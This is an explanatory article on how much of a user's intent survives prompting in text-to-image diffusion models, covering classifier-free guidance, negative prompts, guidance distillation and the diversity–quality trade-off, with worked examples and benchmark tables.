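# How much human intent survives conditioning in controllable generative models

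## What is a conditioned generative model, and where can intent be lost?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples, such as photographs or text, and then produces new examples of the same kind. Most generative models in everyday use also take an input that shapes the output, such as a sentence, a sketch, a body pose or a target score. Researchers call this input the condition and write it c.

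A person who types a sentence into an image generator usually has more in mind than the sentence contains. Their intent is everything they want from the picture, including what they haven't stated and what they haven't decided yet. The sentence, which is the condition here, carries some of that intent into the model, which produces a picture that fits the condition more or less well. Most research on how much intent survives concerns images, and so do the examples below.

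### Drawing from a distribution

A computer stores an image as a long list of numbers. A colour picture 1,024 pixels wide and 1,024 high has three colour values per pixel, or a little over three million numbers. A generative model represents a probability distribution p(x) over all such lists, with high probability for those that look like photographs and almost none for those that look like television static. Lu (2026) explains in a textbook that there is no single best picture of a horse, only a wide range of plausible ones, so generating a horse means picking one at random from that range.

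Nobody can write down the true distribution of photographs, so developers work from a finite dataset. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) describes training as a search for the network settings that bring the model's distribution close to the one behind the data. The standard measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Minimising it makes the training examples as probable as possible under the model. The divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the data, so this training pushes a model to cover all of the data, including odd cases.

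Conditioning replaces p(x) with p(x|c), the distribution of images given the condition c. If c is "a brown horse in snow", the probability moves to pictures of brown horses in snow. This distribution describes the pictures that go with those words in the training data, and the training objective includes nothing about the person writing the prompt. A good sample from p(x|c) may therefore match what many other people would mean by the same sentence, but not what this user meant.

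### From noise to picture

Many current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, set out the recipe compactly. For training, take a clean image x, draw random noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

z = αx + σε, with α² + σ² = 1

The mix is mostly noise when σ is large and mostly picture when σ is small. The network receives z, the noise level and the condition c, and predicts the noise that went into the mix. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the true noise. Conditioning needs no extra components because c is another input.

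To make a new image, the sampler works from noise back to picture:

1. Draw z as pure random noise.
2. Feed z, the noise level and c to the network, which returns a noise prediction ε̂.
3. Convert that into an estimate of the clean image, x̂ = (z − σε̂)/α. Some networks predict the clean image directly. With z in hand, either prediction gives the other.
4. Replace z with a slightly less noisy version, a weighted mix of the old z and x̂, usually with a little fresh noise.
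5. Return to step 2 at the lower noise level. After the last round, x̂ is the image.

Sampling continues past the first x̂ because that prediction is a blur. At the start, almost any picture is compatible with z, and a network that minimises squared error predicts something like the average of them. *Self-Evaluation Unlocks Any-Step Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) makes the same point in terms of motion: the network's prediction gives only the local direction of travel, so one long jump tends to give a poor result. Small steps let the picture develop from coarse to fine. According to *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026), the overall layout forms in the early steps.

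Most real systems run the loop on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) explains that in rectified-flow models such as FLUX.2, the network predicts a velocity from noise towards data along a straighter path, which can save steps. Autoregressive models such as Hunyuan Image 3.0 instead cut the image into discrete tokens and predict them one at a time, much as a language model predicts words. Many diffusion systems also exaggerate the effect of c at step 2 through classifier-free guidance, which the next section explains.

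A text encoder first turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, the c in the formulas, because the image network can't take words directly. *Not all tokens contribute equally to diffusion learning* (2026) lists CLIP, T5 and larger models that handle both text and images as possible encoders. The image network then uses the vectors through attention, which gives each region of the picture a weighted mix of information from the words.

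The result also depends on the seed, a number that initializes the random number generator and so fixes the noise in step 1. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) names the prompt and the seed as the main sources of variation in what a trained diffusion model produces. With the same prompt and a new seed, the loop starts from different noise and produces a different picture, which is another draw from the same p(x|c).

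How different that picture is depends on the prompt and the model. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) reports that short prompts give a wide range of pictures and long ones a much narrower range. *Breaking the Lock-in* reports that recent models often produce similar compositions whatever the seed. This variation under a fixed condition is usually called diversity.

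### One prompt, from the idea to the verdict

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) fills templates with random words to generate test prompts, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". This prompt has seven atoms, or checkable elements: four, white, bicycles, in front of, three, plastic, cows. Probably nobody has ever wanted this picture, but suppose the organiser of a bicycle race through dairy country wants it for a poster. She imagines about four white racing bikes leaning on a fence, and in the field behind them three life-size plastic cows of the kind that stand outside farm shops. She types the nine-word prompt.

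The first loss is the unsaid. The fence, the field, the racing bikes and the size of the cows never reach the model. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, give a more ordinary example, a hiker who asks for "an app icon for hiking" and has not said whether the icon should show mountains, boots, a backpack or a trail. They also write the problem down formally. Let U(x) be how well an image x fits what this particular person wants. The best prompt is then the one that maximises the average of U over the images it leads to:

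c* = argmax over c of E[U(x)], with x drawn from p(x|c)

Neither the person nor the system can solve this alone. The person knows U, at least roughly, but doesn't know how the model maps prompts to pictures, and the system has p(x|c) but not U.

Silence in a prompt is also ambiguous. The organiser may have left out the fence because she doesn't care about it, or because it seemed too obvious to mention. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) models both possibilities with a simulated user who has a full description of the wanted image but sends an incomplete request. The user answers questions truthfully, saying "no preference" wherever the description has no answer. But Wen and colleagues found, in a study with 128 participants, that questions about their pictures helped people discover preferences they could not at first put into words, so part of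 the intent may not exist yet when the user sends the prompt. The model's learned tendencies and the random seed fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example: "an image of an apple" doesn't specify a colour, but every sample has to have one.

Intent can next be lost when the text encoder misrepresents the prompt. The organiser might get white cows and plastic bicycles. *TIE* (2026) describes two such failures in the CLIP encoders of the Stable Diffusion family: concept loss, in which something in the prompt is missing from the picture, and concept confusion, in which an attribute attaches to the wrong object. CLIP learns by matching whole captions to whole images, and *CCG Diffusion* (2026) suggests that this training does little to make it encode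 which adjective belongs to which noun. A language model used as the encoder, such as Gemma in the image generator Sana, represents those pairings more readily. CLIP also takes at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the end of a longer prompt is cut off.

There is some evidence that a better encoder would not cure misreading. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) describes an experiment that stripped the word vectors of all information about their context and fed them to existing image models. The pictures stayed good and still followed the prompts, even complex ones involving attributes, positions and numbers. If the image network makes so little use of the contextual information the encoder provides, some of the misreading probably happens there, and richer vectors would help less than one might hope.

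Intent can also be lost because the picture may lie outside what the model can make, however good the prompt. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) separates this limit (producibility) from how well a person can guide the model to a particular picture within its range (steerability). The exact number of bicycles is likely to be a problem. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* reports that counting, exact lettering and binding attributes to several objects remain comparatively hard for every system it compared. Its explanation is that the smooth, continuous features inside these models suit a colour palette better than the number four. That sounds plausible, but it is an after-the-fact explanation, not an experimental result.

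Intent can also be lost to an unlucky sample, because each click draws one picture at random and may miss a picture well within the model's range. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) tested this with Stable Diffusion 2.1, now an old model. For each of five seeds, the model made 480 images from prompts that asked for four of some object, and a second model counted the objects. The best seed gave the right number 41.0% of the time and the worst 28.3%. With object categories outside the first test, the best seed scored 38.3% and the worst 17.5%. Newer models count better, but they still draw at random. If a fraction q of the samples is right, then n independent tries contain at least one good picture with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1/3 and four tries, that is about 80%, which is one reason to offer users several pictures at once. There is no sharp boundary between unlucky and unproducible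 pictures, since one that turns up once in ten million draws is practically unobtainable.

Finally, someone has to judge whether the result is acceptable, and that judgment can be wrong. The organiser may miss that the third cow, half hidden behind a wheel, is two cows. Software also makes mistakes. An earlier benchmark, GenEval, assessed positions using the rectangles that an object detector draws around things. Kamath and colleagues point out that it would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two rectangles overlap too much. The rectangles around bicycles in front of cows overlap in the same way. A picture that is exactly what the person wanted may therefore be discarded.

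### Adherence and intent

We can judge the poster by prompt adherence or by intent transmission. Prompt adherence is how well the picture matches the prompt, checked on each of the seven atoms, such as whether there are four bicycles and whether they are white. Intent transmission is how well the picture matches what the organiser wanted, represented by the function U above. Because the prompt holds only part of the intent, a picture can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

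Suppose the model returns a photograph of a desk with four white toy bicycles lined up in front of three plastic cow figurines. Every atom holds, so adherence is perfect, but the picture is useless as a poster for a bicycle race. Now suppose it returns five white racing bikes on a fence, with three big plastic cows in the field behind. The picture fails under the strict rule that every atom must hold, because the count is wrong. But the organiser wrote "four" only because she had to write some number, so she sends it to the printer anyway.

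*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows something similar in real image generators, using prompts that mention a thing without asking for it to be in the scene. For "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", Gemini put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner, although the comparison called only for a fierce coach. The usual automatic scores are higher for such pictures because the prompt contains the word "tiger" and the picture contains a tiger. Older scoring methods treat the missing tiger as a defect in a picture that shows only a fierce coach, even though that picture serves the intent.

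All eight systems that Huang and colleagues tested made this kind of mistake, in 41% to 73% of images. The researchers kept most of the prompts because a generator had already failed on them, so an ordinary user would see much lower rates. Inside one of the image networks, things the user only mentions get almost as much attention as things the user requests, and the cue words that should keep the mentioned things out of the scene get less attention than ordinary words.

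The tiger can be explained as a failure of scoring. Any competent reader knows that the sentence doesn't ask for a tiger, so a good enough judge would mark it as poor adherence, and the two standards would agree again. The toy bicycles are a clearer example of the standards disagreeing, because no judge, however good, can find the fence or the life-size cows in the nine words. Better reading of prompts can close the gap that Huang and colleagues measured, but the organiser's gap closes only if more of her intent gets into the condition or the model's output happens to match it.

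### Measures that recur in this research

Intent is hard to observe, so researchers mostly measure other things. Several standard measures rely on Inception, an image classification neural network whose internal activations roughly summarize what a picture contains.

- Inception Score (IS) runs generated images through the classifier. It is high when the classifier is confident about each image and when the images as a whole spread over many classes. Pictures that are easy to classify score well by design, as Ho and Salimans note, and the score involves no comparison with real photographs.
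- Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does make that comparison. It fits one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the activations of real images and another to those of generated images, and reports the distance between the two. Lower is better, and a bad value can come from poor pictures or from too little variety.
- Precision and recall separate those two faults. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region of feature space that real images occupy. Recall is the share of real images that fall in the region that generated ones occupy, so it drops when a model leaves out part of the variety in the data.
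- The Vendi score measures variety alone. It takes the similarities between all pairs of images in a set and computes an effective number of distinct images from them (the exponential of the entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues, after division by the number of images). Ten identical pictures score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10.

None of these checks the picture against the prompt. Many researchers do this with CLIP, which is also used as a text encoder. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, trained on a large set of captioned pictures to give matching pairs similar vectors. The similarity between a picture's vector and the prompt's vector, called the CLIPScore, is a quick estimate of how well they fit. In *GenEval*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) consider both FID and CLIPScore unsuited to fine-grained checks of single pictures.

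Vision-language models allow such checks because they accept images as well as text and can answer questions about what an image shows. *ConceptMix++* (2025), for example, asks GPT-4o "Does the image contain exactly 4 cows?" and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. A model used this way is called a judge model.

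## How does classifier-free guidance strengthen a prompt?

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, report that plain conditional sampling from diffusion models tends to give incoherent pictures that stray from the prompt, even with large models, for reasons that remain unclear. This is puzzling because a model that has learned p(x|c), the distribution of pictures x given a prompt c, should already follow the prompt. To compensate, developers give the prompt extra weight at sampling time, usually with classifier-free guidance. At each step, the sampler runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, then pushes the prediction further in the direction in which the prompt moved it. The guidance strength γ sets how far, and at γ = 1 there is no extra push.

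### Guidance with a separate classifier

An older method, classifier guidance, is easier to understand. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) developed it in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with class labels such as "Pembroke Welsh corgi". The label serves as the prompt.

The method works with the score, written ∇log p(x), which is the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises log p(x) fastest. A diffusion network already estimates it. Its noise prediction is roughly −σ times the score of the noisy image, since taking out noise and moving towards more probable images amount to the same thing. Bayes' rule gives p(x|c) = p(x)p(c|x)/p(c), and p(c) does not depend on the picture, so it disappears from the gradient:

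∇log p(x|c) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(c|x)

The first term on the right comes from a diffusion model trained without labels. The second comes from a classifier, a network that estimates the probability p(c|x) that picture x belongs to class c. In theory, adding the two at every sampling step turns an unconditional model into a conditional one.

Dhariwal and Nichol found that when they used a classifier's unscaled gradient, the classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50% chance of belonging to the intended class, but the pictures did not look like that class. When they scaled the gradient up, the classifier's probability rose to nearly 100%. With the gradient multiplied by ten, the corgis looked like corgis, and FID on ImageNet fell from 33.0 to 12.0.

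Multiplying the gradient by s has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power s, because s∇log p(c|x) = ∇log p(c|x)ˢ. If the classifier gives two pictures probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the first has an advantage of 1.5 to 1 at s = 1, about 3.4 to 1 at s = 3, and about 58 to 1 at s = 10. Scaling therefore favours the pictures to which the classifier gives the highest probabilities, and somewhat reduces variety.

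Ho and Salimans wanted to drop the classifier for several reasons. It is an extra network to train, and it has to learn from images at every noise level, so a standard pretrained classifier can't be used. They also suspected that guidance might be improving Inception Score and FID by fooling the classifier network that both metrics depend on. Guidance changes pixels along a classifier's gradient, which is also how researchers make adversarial examples, images that fool a classifier without looking any different to a person. Classifier guidance also needs labelled data, as Dhariwal and Nichol acknowledge, and a prompt such as a sentence about bicycles and cows doesn't match any class label.

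### One network, two predictions

Classifier-free guidance changes training only by randomly replacing a small share of the pictures' labels or captions with a blank, written ∅. One network therefore learns to predict both with the label or caption, ε(z, c), and without it, ε(z, ∅). Ho and Salimans tried blanking out 10%, 20% and 50% of the labels. The two lower rates worked about equally well and 50% was consistently worse, so the network needs only a small share of its capacity for predicting without labels.

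At each sampling step the program then does the following:

1. Feed the noisy image z to the network with the prompt, which gives ε(z, c).
2. Feed in the same z with the blank, which gives ε(z, ∅).
3. Combine them: ε̃ = γ ε(z, c) + (1 − γ) ε(z, ∅).
4. Use ε̃ in place of the ordinary noise prediction to estimate the clean image and take the next step.

Ho and Salimans write the strength as w, where γ = 1 + w. The combination is easier to read after rearrangement:

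ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + γ [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

The term in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes. At γ = 0 the sampler ignores the prompt, at γ = 1 it does ordinary conditional sampling, and at γ = 3 it triples the difference. The same rule holds for estimates of the clean image, because the weights γ and 1 − γ add up to 1. If the network estimates a pixel's brightness at 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, guidance at γ = 3 uses 0.8, a value that the network did not predict and was not trained to produce.

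Early in sampling, the estimates of the clean image with and without the prompt are both blurred averages, and the prompt narrows down which pictures go into the average. For the race organiser's poster, the two estimates might differ by some white near the bottom and some green behind it. Guidance exaggerates that difference before the details form.

### The classifier implied by the two predictions

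The name is slightly misleading, because a classifier is still there in the mathematics. Turn Bayes' rule round and it gives

p(c|x) ∝ p(x|c)/p(x)

where ∝ means "proportional to" as x varies. A model that can say how probable a picture is with the prompt and without it therefore implies a classifier. The gradient of that classifier's log probability is ∇log p(x|c) − ∇log p(x), which is the bracket in the guidance formula apart from the factor −σ. Substituting it gives the guided score:

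∇log p(x) + γ∇log p(c|x) = ∇log [p(x) p(c|x)^γ]

The sharpened target is p(x)p(c|x)^γ. At γ = 1, it equals p(x|c) up to a constant. When γ is above 1, it gives extra probability to pictures that the implied classifier most confidently matches to the prompt. The target can also be written as p(x|c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ). This form shows the subtraction, because the exponent on p(x) is negative when γ is above 1, so a picture loses probability for being common in general.

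Ho and Salimans caution that the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions is not, in general, the gradient of any real classifier, because the predictions come from a neural network whose outputs need not be the gradient of anything. Applying Bayes' rule to an imperfect generative model also doesn't guarantee a good classifier. Ho and Salimans found experimentally that the method works. Inception Score and FID could improve even though the sampler followed no classifier's gradient, which settled their suspicion that the gains depended on one.

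Features that are equally common with and without the prompt cancel out in the ratio p(x|c)/p(x), so guidance strengthens the features that, in the model's learned distribution, distinguish this prompt's pictures from typical ones. Those features may not be what the person who wrote the prompt meant.

Suppose that most training captions mentioning plastic cows belong to photographs of toys. Tabletops and shallow focus are then more common in pictures with such captions than in other pictures, so a higher γ makes them more likely, even though the organiser wanted life-size cows in a field. She also imagined a fence but did not mention it, and a higher γ does not make one more likely unless fences also tend to appear with such captions.

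Guidance also amplifies misreadings of the prompt. If the text encoder attaches "plastic" to the bicycles, the prediction with the prompt leans towards plastic bicycles. The prediction without the prompt doesn't contain this error, so the error remains in the difference between the two predictions, and guidance multiplies it. If the network hardly distinguishes "four" from "several", the number contributes little to that difference, and tripling its contribution may still not be enough to get the count right.

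### A worked example

Reduce a picture to a single number x, say the amount of snow in it, on a scale where the average picture scores 0. Let p(x) be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. A user asks for "a horse in snow", and the pictures that go with those words have p(x|c) normal with mean 2 and variance 1. With γ = 3 the logarithm of the sharpened target is, up to a constant,

3 × [−(x − 2)²/2] − 2 × [−x²/8] = −1.25x² + 6x − 6

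This is again a normal distribution, with variance 1/(2 × 1.25) = 0.4 and mean 6/2.5 = 2.4. The typical picture now has more snow than the typical picture that matches the prompt, and the pictures vary less.

The overshoot occurs because the most distinctive snowy picture differs from the most representative one. Pictures with this caption are centred on x = 2, but the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) peaks at x = 8/3, or about 2.67, because pictures there are still fairly common with the caption and rarer without it. As γ grows, the target's mean, 8γ/(3γ + 1), moves from 2 towards 2.67 and its variance shrinks towards zero.

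Suppose the user wanted only a dusting of snow, with x below 1. Ordinary conditional sampling produces such a picture about 16% of the time, compared with about 1.3% under the sharpened target. The implied classifier would score the guided pictures as better matches for the prompt, even though they would suit this user less often. Guidance would help a user who wanted a snowdrift.

### Guided sampling misses the sharpened target

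Bradley and Nakkiran show that a guided sampler doesn't draw from the sharpened target, although people often assume it does. An ordinary diffusion sampler works because the scores it follows at different noise levels all belong to blurred versions of one distribution. Guidance blurs p(x|c) and p(x) separately, then combines them with the powers γ and 1 − γ at each noise level. Sampling from the target would require combining them before blurring, which gives a different distribution. The guided scores therefore belong to no known noising process, so the usual guarantee about which distribution the sampler produces no longer holds.

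Where it does end up depends on the type of sampler. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at every step, while a deterministic one gets all its randomness from the starting noise. Without guidance the two produce the same distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran solved the guided versions exactly for a simple case in which p(x) has variance 2, p(x|c) has variance 1 and both have mean 0. At γ = 3 the target has variance 0.5, the stochastic sampler gives 0.39 and the deterministic sampler 0.25. Their method gives the following results for the snow example:

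| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional sampling (γ = 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Sharpened target (γ = 3) | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Stochastic guided sampling (γ = 3) | 2.63 | 0.27 |
| Deterministic guided sampling (γ = 3) | 3 | 0.06 |

The deterministic sampler overshoots so far that an average snowy picture, at x = 2, lies four standard deviations below the mean of the sampler's output. That mean even exceeds 2.67, the upper limit of the target's mean at any guidance strength.

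Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived an exact formula for what a deterministic guided sampler draws from. It is the sharpened target multiplied by a correction:

exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) ∫ g² ‖∇log p(x|c) − ∇log p(x)‖² dt)

The integral follows a sample's path through the noise levels, using the scores of the noisy distributions at each level, and g² is the rate at which noise is added. When γ is above 1, the correction lowers the probability of any picture whose path passes through regions where the two scores disagree strongly. In the snow example, the two scores agree at x = 2(4 + t)/3, where t is the variance of the added noise. This point is 2.67 with no noise and increases with t, which explains why the samples drift past 2.67.

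A second example from Bradley and Nakkiran is a bigger problem for the idea of a sharpened target. Its two classes are so far apart that the sharpened target is practically the same as p(x|c). Guided sampling still shifted the mean away from that target, and the deterministic version produced a lopsided distribution. The two classes overlap at high noise, so guidance can still push samples away from the other class even though the clean images never overlap.

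They also describe what the stochastic sampler does instead. In the limit of very small steps, each guided step amounts to an ordinary denoising step for p(x|c) followed by a small correction towards a version of the target with exponent 2γ − 1, which is 5 when γ = 3. The correction moves the sample slightly towards higher probability and adds fresh noise. One correction per step isn't enough to reach that version, so the sampler settles somewhere in between, and no simple formula in p(x) and p(x|c) is known for the resulting distribution.

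Images have far more than one dimension, so the distortion might shrink in more realistic settings. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* that it does. They simulated guidance towards one of two normally distributed clusters. In 2 dimensions the samples overshot and bunched together, but in 200 dimensions the effect practically vanished, even at γ = 16. They attribute this to two phases of sampling. At first a sample could still end up in either class, and guidance settles which one sooner. After that the classes no longer overlap, so the conditional and unconditional predictions coincide and the guidance term drops out.

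This probably explains part of why guidance does less damage than the one-dimensional calculations suggest. But the result assumes exact scores and cleanly separated classes, and prompts don't divide pictures that way. Light snow, for example, shades into heavy snow. High dimension alone also doesn't remove the exaggeration, since Ho and Salimans saw unnaturally saturated colours at γ = 4 in ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, which have 49,152 dimensions.

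In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe that a network makes much worse pictures from a blank prompt than from a real one, so the unconditional prediction is better thought of as a crude approximation. They model p(x) as a single normal distribution and p(x|c) as several clusters at equal distances around its centre, and solve the guided sampler exactly. Guidance multiplies each cluster's offset from the centre by γ, which exaggerates the cluster's particular features. As γ rises, the samples also concentrate around the one picture that the sampler would make if the starting noise were all zeros.

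In Pfrommer and colleagues' one-dimensional case, the clusters are at −3 and 3. At γ = 3, the first effect alone would move them to −9 and 9, but the second pulls the samples part of the way back towards the middle. This pull has a limit, so the variety never disappears. They also found both effects in large pretrained image models, which makes their account more convincing than a purely theoretical one.

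With a perfect network, γ = 1 would reproduce p(x|c) exactly, so the distortion guidance adds needs a justification. Bradley and Nakkiran offer two, and think both are probably right. The training pictures include many cluttered web images, and people may prefer a distorted version of that distribution. Guidance may also compensate for the network's errors. In one of their simulations, a small network learned the score accurately near the largest cluster of data and badly elsewhere. With guidance at γ = 3, the samples stayed near that cluster, and the learned sampler came much closer to the ideal one. On either account, guidance helps by avoiding unusual pictures, which suits users with ordinary requests but doesn't help someone who wants an unusual picture.

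### What the classifier view adds

If guidance works through an implied classifier, its successes and failures should resemble a classifier's. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, tested this on one-dimensional data with two classes, clustered narrowly at −1 and 1. Without guidance, samples moved from noise to their cluster along fairly straight paths. Both classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance bent the paths away from 0, where a classifier can't tell the classes apart.

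Zhao and Schwing tested how much the classifier matters by replacing a flexible one with a simple linear one while keeping the starting noise and the diffusion model fixed. The sampling paths changed completely, and at the natural gradient size many samples ended up in the wrong cluster. They blame the original derivation's assumption that noise enters a picture in the same way whether or not one knows its label. That assumption looks safe, since the program draws the noise without using the label, and errors in the trained networks seem a likelier cause. Either way, they are right that guidance is only as good as its classifier, which in classifier-free guidance is the model's own estimate of which pictures fit a prompt.

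Avoiding the boundary helps a user who wants an unmistakable example, but it would hinder one who wants an animal between a dog and a wolf, or a street as dusk turns to night, because the implied classifier's confidence is lowest for those pictures.

Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, proved that stochastic guided sampling lowers the average of 1/p(c|x), the reciprocal of the classifier's probability, for almost any data distribution. Samples that fit the class poorly dominate this average. A picture with a 1% chance of belonging to the class contributes 100, while one with a 99% chance contributes 1.01. Guidance can therefore lower the average a lot by improving the worst samples, without doing much for pictures that were already good.

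The guarantee applies only to the average over pictures. Jiao and colleagues generated 20 ImageNet pictures for each of 1,000 categories at a range of strengths. At every strength, some pictures had a lower classifier probability than they would have had without guidance. A user who turns up γ after one bad result improves the average result, but the next picture may still be worse. The theorem also concerns only fit to the condition, so it applies to the user's intent only as far as the prompt expresses that intent.

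### Negative prompts

The second prediction doesn't have to use a blank. Users of image generators discovered, according to *VSF* (2025), that they could put a description of something unwanted in its place. This became known as a negative prompt. Writing c⁻ for it, the combination becomes

ε̃ = ε(z, c⁻) + γ [ε(z, c) − ε(z, c⁻)]

*Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) explains that the minus sign turns the description into a list of things to remove. This is useful because models that link pictures and text handle negation badly. If the organiser adds "no toys" to her prompt, she may get toys because the prompt now contains that word. If she puts "toys on a desk" in the negative prompt, the sampler moves away from such pictures. The negative prompt is one of the few ways she can convey a part of her intent that the main prompt can't.

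The same algebra as before gives the corresponding target, p(x|c)^γ p(x|c⁻)^(1−γ). Guidance now amplifies what separates the prompt from the negative prompt instead of what separates it from typical pictures, and features that the two prompts share cancel. If the organiser writes "toy bicycles" as her negative prompt, both predictions lean towards bicycles, so the push towards bicycles weakens along with the push towards toys. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) notes that the negative prompt is both what guidance moves away from and the starting point of the calculation. At γ = 1, the negative prompt has zero weight and therefore no effect.

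The effect of a negative prompt also depends on when the sampler uses it. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) summarises an earlier finding from image generation that negative prompts removed the unwanted feature when used in the middle steps but did almost nothing in the late steps. When used only in the early steps, they could add the feature to a picture that would otherwise not have had it. A negative prompt works by changing the arithmetic of sampling, and it is less reliable than an instruction to a person would be.

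*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) carries the general formula, with any condition to move away from, over to language models.

### Guidance built into the weights

Running the network twice per step is expensive. *IB-Flow* (2026) puts the cost at double per step, and a sampler may take 50 steps. Developers can avoid this with distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to imitate an existing one, the teacher. *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (2022) trains a single student to match the teacher's combined prediction:

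student(z, c, γ) ≈ γ ε(z, c) + (1 − γ) ε(z, ∅)

The student also takes γ as an input, so one network covers a range of guidance strengths with one evaluation per step. *ViLFlow* (2026) uses the same technique for a model that generates text from images. Its student learns partly from the guided teacher and partly from the real data.

Some distilled models don't keep the guidance strength setting. *Simple and Fast Distillation of Diffusion Models* (2024) divides earlier methods into those that give the student model the guidance strength as an input and those that drop it. It instead proposes distilling at γ = 1 and applying guidance afterwards, partly because sampling paths become more complicated, and harder to imitate, as γ rises.

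Distillation can also reduce the number of steps, in some cases from 50 to 2. *IB-Flow* describes the teacher's guidance as the main driver of this reduction. It also reports that existing methods use one fixed guidance strength throughout training, which it says causes visibly over-conditioned pictures.

Guidance was still the norm in 2026. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls it a standard component of state-of-the-art diffusion and flow-matching models, and Jiang and Ma call it the default for conditional generation in diffusion models. Pavasovic and colleagues name DALL-E 3 and Imagen among the systems that adopted it. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (2026) analyses its use outside diffusion, in models that generate images token by token. Some researchers are trying to do without guidance at sampling time, as in *SCALE*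 (2026).

General descriptions of guidance don't show how any particular commercial generator works. A generator that makes only one prediction per step may be a student model, trained to reproduce guidance at a strength its developer chose. If the student doesn't take the guidance strength γ as an input, the user can neither raise it nor return to ordinary conditional sampling. The standard negative prompt also stops working, because it replaces a second prediction that the model doesn't make. *VSF* proposes a substitute for such few-step models.

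## What does stronger guidance cost in diversity and quality?

Guided pictures tend to look better and fit the prompt better, but they also look more alike. Ho and Salimans measured this exchange when they introduced classifier-free guidance. They trained a model on ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, with class labels as the condition, and generated 50,000 pictures at each of a range of strengths. With 256 sampling steps they got these results:

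| Guidance strength γ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

The Inception Score keeps improving up to the strongest setting, while FID is best at γ = 1.3 and then gets steadily worse. The Inception Score doesn't measure variety within a class, so a model that produced only one perfect image for each of the 1,000 classes would score extremely well. FID gets worse when that variety is lost. Its values at γ = 1 and γ = 2 are close, probably because the unguided set contains many bad images and the guided set has too little variety.

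The best guidance strength also depends on the model. In Ho and Salimans's best model for 64 by 64 pixel images, FID was lowest at γ = 1.1, and at γ = 1.2 it was worse than with no guidance.

Dhariwal and Nichol had already found that, with classifier guidance, a higher Inception Score came with less variety. FID alone can't isolate that loss, because it also reflects picture quality. Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, report precision and recall separately for a larger ImageNet model at 512 by 512 pixels. When they raised a constant γ from 1.2 to 2, the pictures became more realistic, with precision rising from 80.3% to 89.7%, but covered less of the real variety, with recall falling from 78.3% to 70.4%.

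Text prompts give a similar result, though the strongest guidance complicates it. Jiang and Ma ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. They calculated the Vendi score from 16 pictures for each of 100 captions, so it can range from 1 to 16. ImageReward is a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer.

| γ | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Colour saturation | FID | Vendi score |
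|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.15 | −0.50 | 0.21 | 74.4 | 6.54 |
| 7 | 31.29 | −0.10 | 0.26 | 67.7 | 5.40 |
| 11 | 31.38 | −0.03 | 0.32 | 68.7 | 5.18 |
| 15 | 31.29 | −0.06 | 0.38 | 71.6 | 5.27 |
| 23 | 30.64 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 82.3 | 5.67 |

CLIPScore peaks around γ = 11 and then falls, so very strong guidance reduces even the adherence to captions that it is meant to improve. The real photographs that people wrote these captions for score only 30.57, which is lower than the pictures generated at γ = 7. The generated pictures' higher score looks more like a result of exaggeration than of better understanding.

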